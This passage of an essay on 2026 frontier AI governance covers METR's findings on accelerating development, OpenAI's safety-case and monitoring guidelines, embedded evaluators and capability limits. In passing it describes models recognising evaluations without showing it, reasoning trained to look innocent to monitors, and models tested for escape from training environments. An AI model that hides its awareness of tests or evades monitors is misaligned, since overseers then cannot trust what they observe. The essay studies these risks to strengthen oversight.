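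Recent evidence suggests that the time between rounds is shrinking relative to the pace of AI improvement. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR warned that its index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the improvement. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If repairs still take as long as before, models now change about twice as much during each one. AI may speed up repairs too, but METR's estimate doesn't cover that.

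In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz took the report as a sign that time is running out. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could slow progress.

### A first attempt that has to succeed

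The first AI system able to cause irreversible harm has to be safe on the first attempt, but it may still be possible to learn beforehand how to make it safe. The deadline argument doesn't rule this out, though people sometimes conclude that it does. Similarly, a parachutist's first jump has to go well, but the manufacturer can first drop the parachute many times with a sandbag. These tests show whether the canopy opens, but not whether a frightened person will remember to pull the cord.

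Earlier experiments help only to the extent that their lessons apply to the real system. For example, a system might have a 20% chance of being safe without any experiments. Experiments would raise this to 80% if their lessons apply, and would do nothing if they don't. If the lessons are as likely to apply as not, the first critical attempt has a 50% chance of success, which is far better than 20% but still a terrible risk.

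There may also be many critical attempts. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of making such a system safe, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

Experiments are also limited because a developer whose model fails a laboratory test can decide that the test was unrealistic and continue, whereas engineers can't ignore a collapsed bridge. Somebody therefore needs the authority to stop the work and a rule about when to use it.

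### Arguments for safety before training continues

OpenAI began to write such rules after the attack on Hugging Face. It also applied the idea of small steps to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the August delay to its largest planned training run to try smaller runs, which let it see how the model behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

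On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has written that such a case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

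The proposal reverses the burden of proof that Brundage complained about, since the people who want to continue training must argue that it is safe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

But a safety case by itself only organizes evidence that the developer already has, and under these guidelines the developer's own managers judge it. If staff keep rewriting a rejected case until the managers accept it, they are selecting for arguments that convince managers, much as RLHF selects for answers that convince raters. Review by several managers helps little if they all trust the same misleading test.

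Some of OpenAI's guidelines protect independent observation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the automatic graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Training then can't directly reward reasoning for looking innocent, so the reasoning stays more useful to the monitors that read it. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do.

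Another guideline is that developers should track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and stop if the rate passes a threshold. This is sensible as an alarm, but the measurement could become a target. A developer who keeps adjusting training until the rate falls below the threshold may end up with a model that recognizes tests without showing it.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. It says these requirements slow its releases.

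All this is still new and rough. Karnofsky (2024) had already defended starting this way in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt imperfect rules early and improve them through use. He suggested that critics should look less at missing rigor and more at how often companies revise the rules and whether they settle the open questions. That seems right as long as outsiders can see the revisions, since a company can also revise its rules to fit what it has already decided to do.

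### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic began carrying out its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access have less freedom and need approval to publish.

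Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

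METR's November report is the best evidence so far that deep access can reveal something new, although that project began earlier and is separate from the embedded team. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated how much development was speeding up. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing Anthropic's released models, because part of the evidence came from unreleased models.

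However, readers can't check the conclusion. Infobae reports METR's complaint that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

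Embedded evaluators add independent observation, at least for now. They could lose that independence, even without bribes or threats, if a company shows them each version of a model and retrains until they stop objecting. Their approval then becomes one more score to optimize, and it will become less informative, as any reused test does. They can resist this by choosing their own questions, drawing their own samples of transcripts, and keeping some of their methods secret from the people who train the models.

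### Limits that wait for better monitoring

OpenAI's most recent proposals would make increases in capability depend on progress in safety. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring. Such limits would answer the deadline argument, because developers could take as many rounds of repair as they needed before the next step.

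Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit set just above that range would give developers a stopping point chosen before they reach the danger, as Mowshowitz asked.

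But perplexity is also a proxy, and Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Developers could stay within the limit and still build much more capable systems, so he wants other measurements as well. Laboratories also use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify them.

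On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals, and cited the disadvantage it had suffered from its own pause in September. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.
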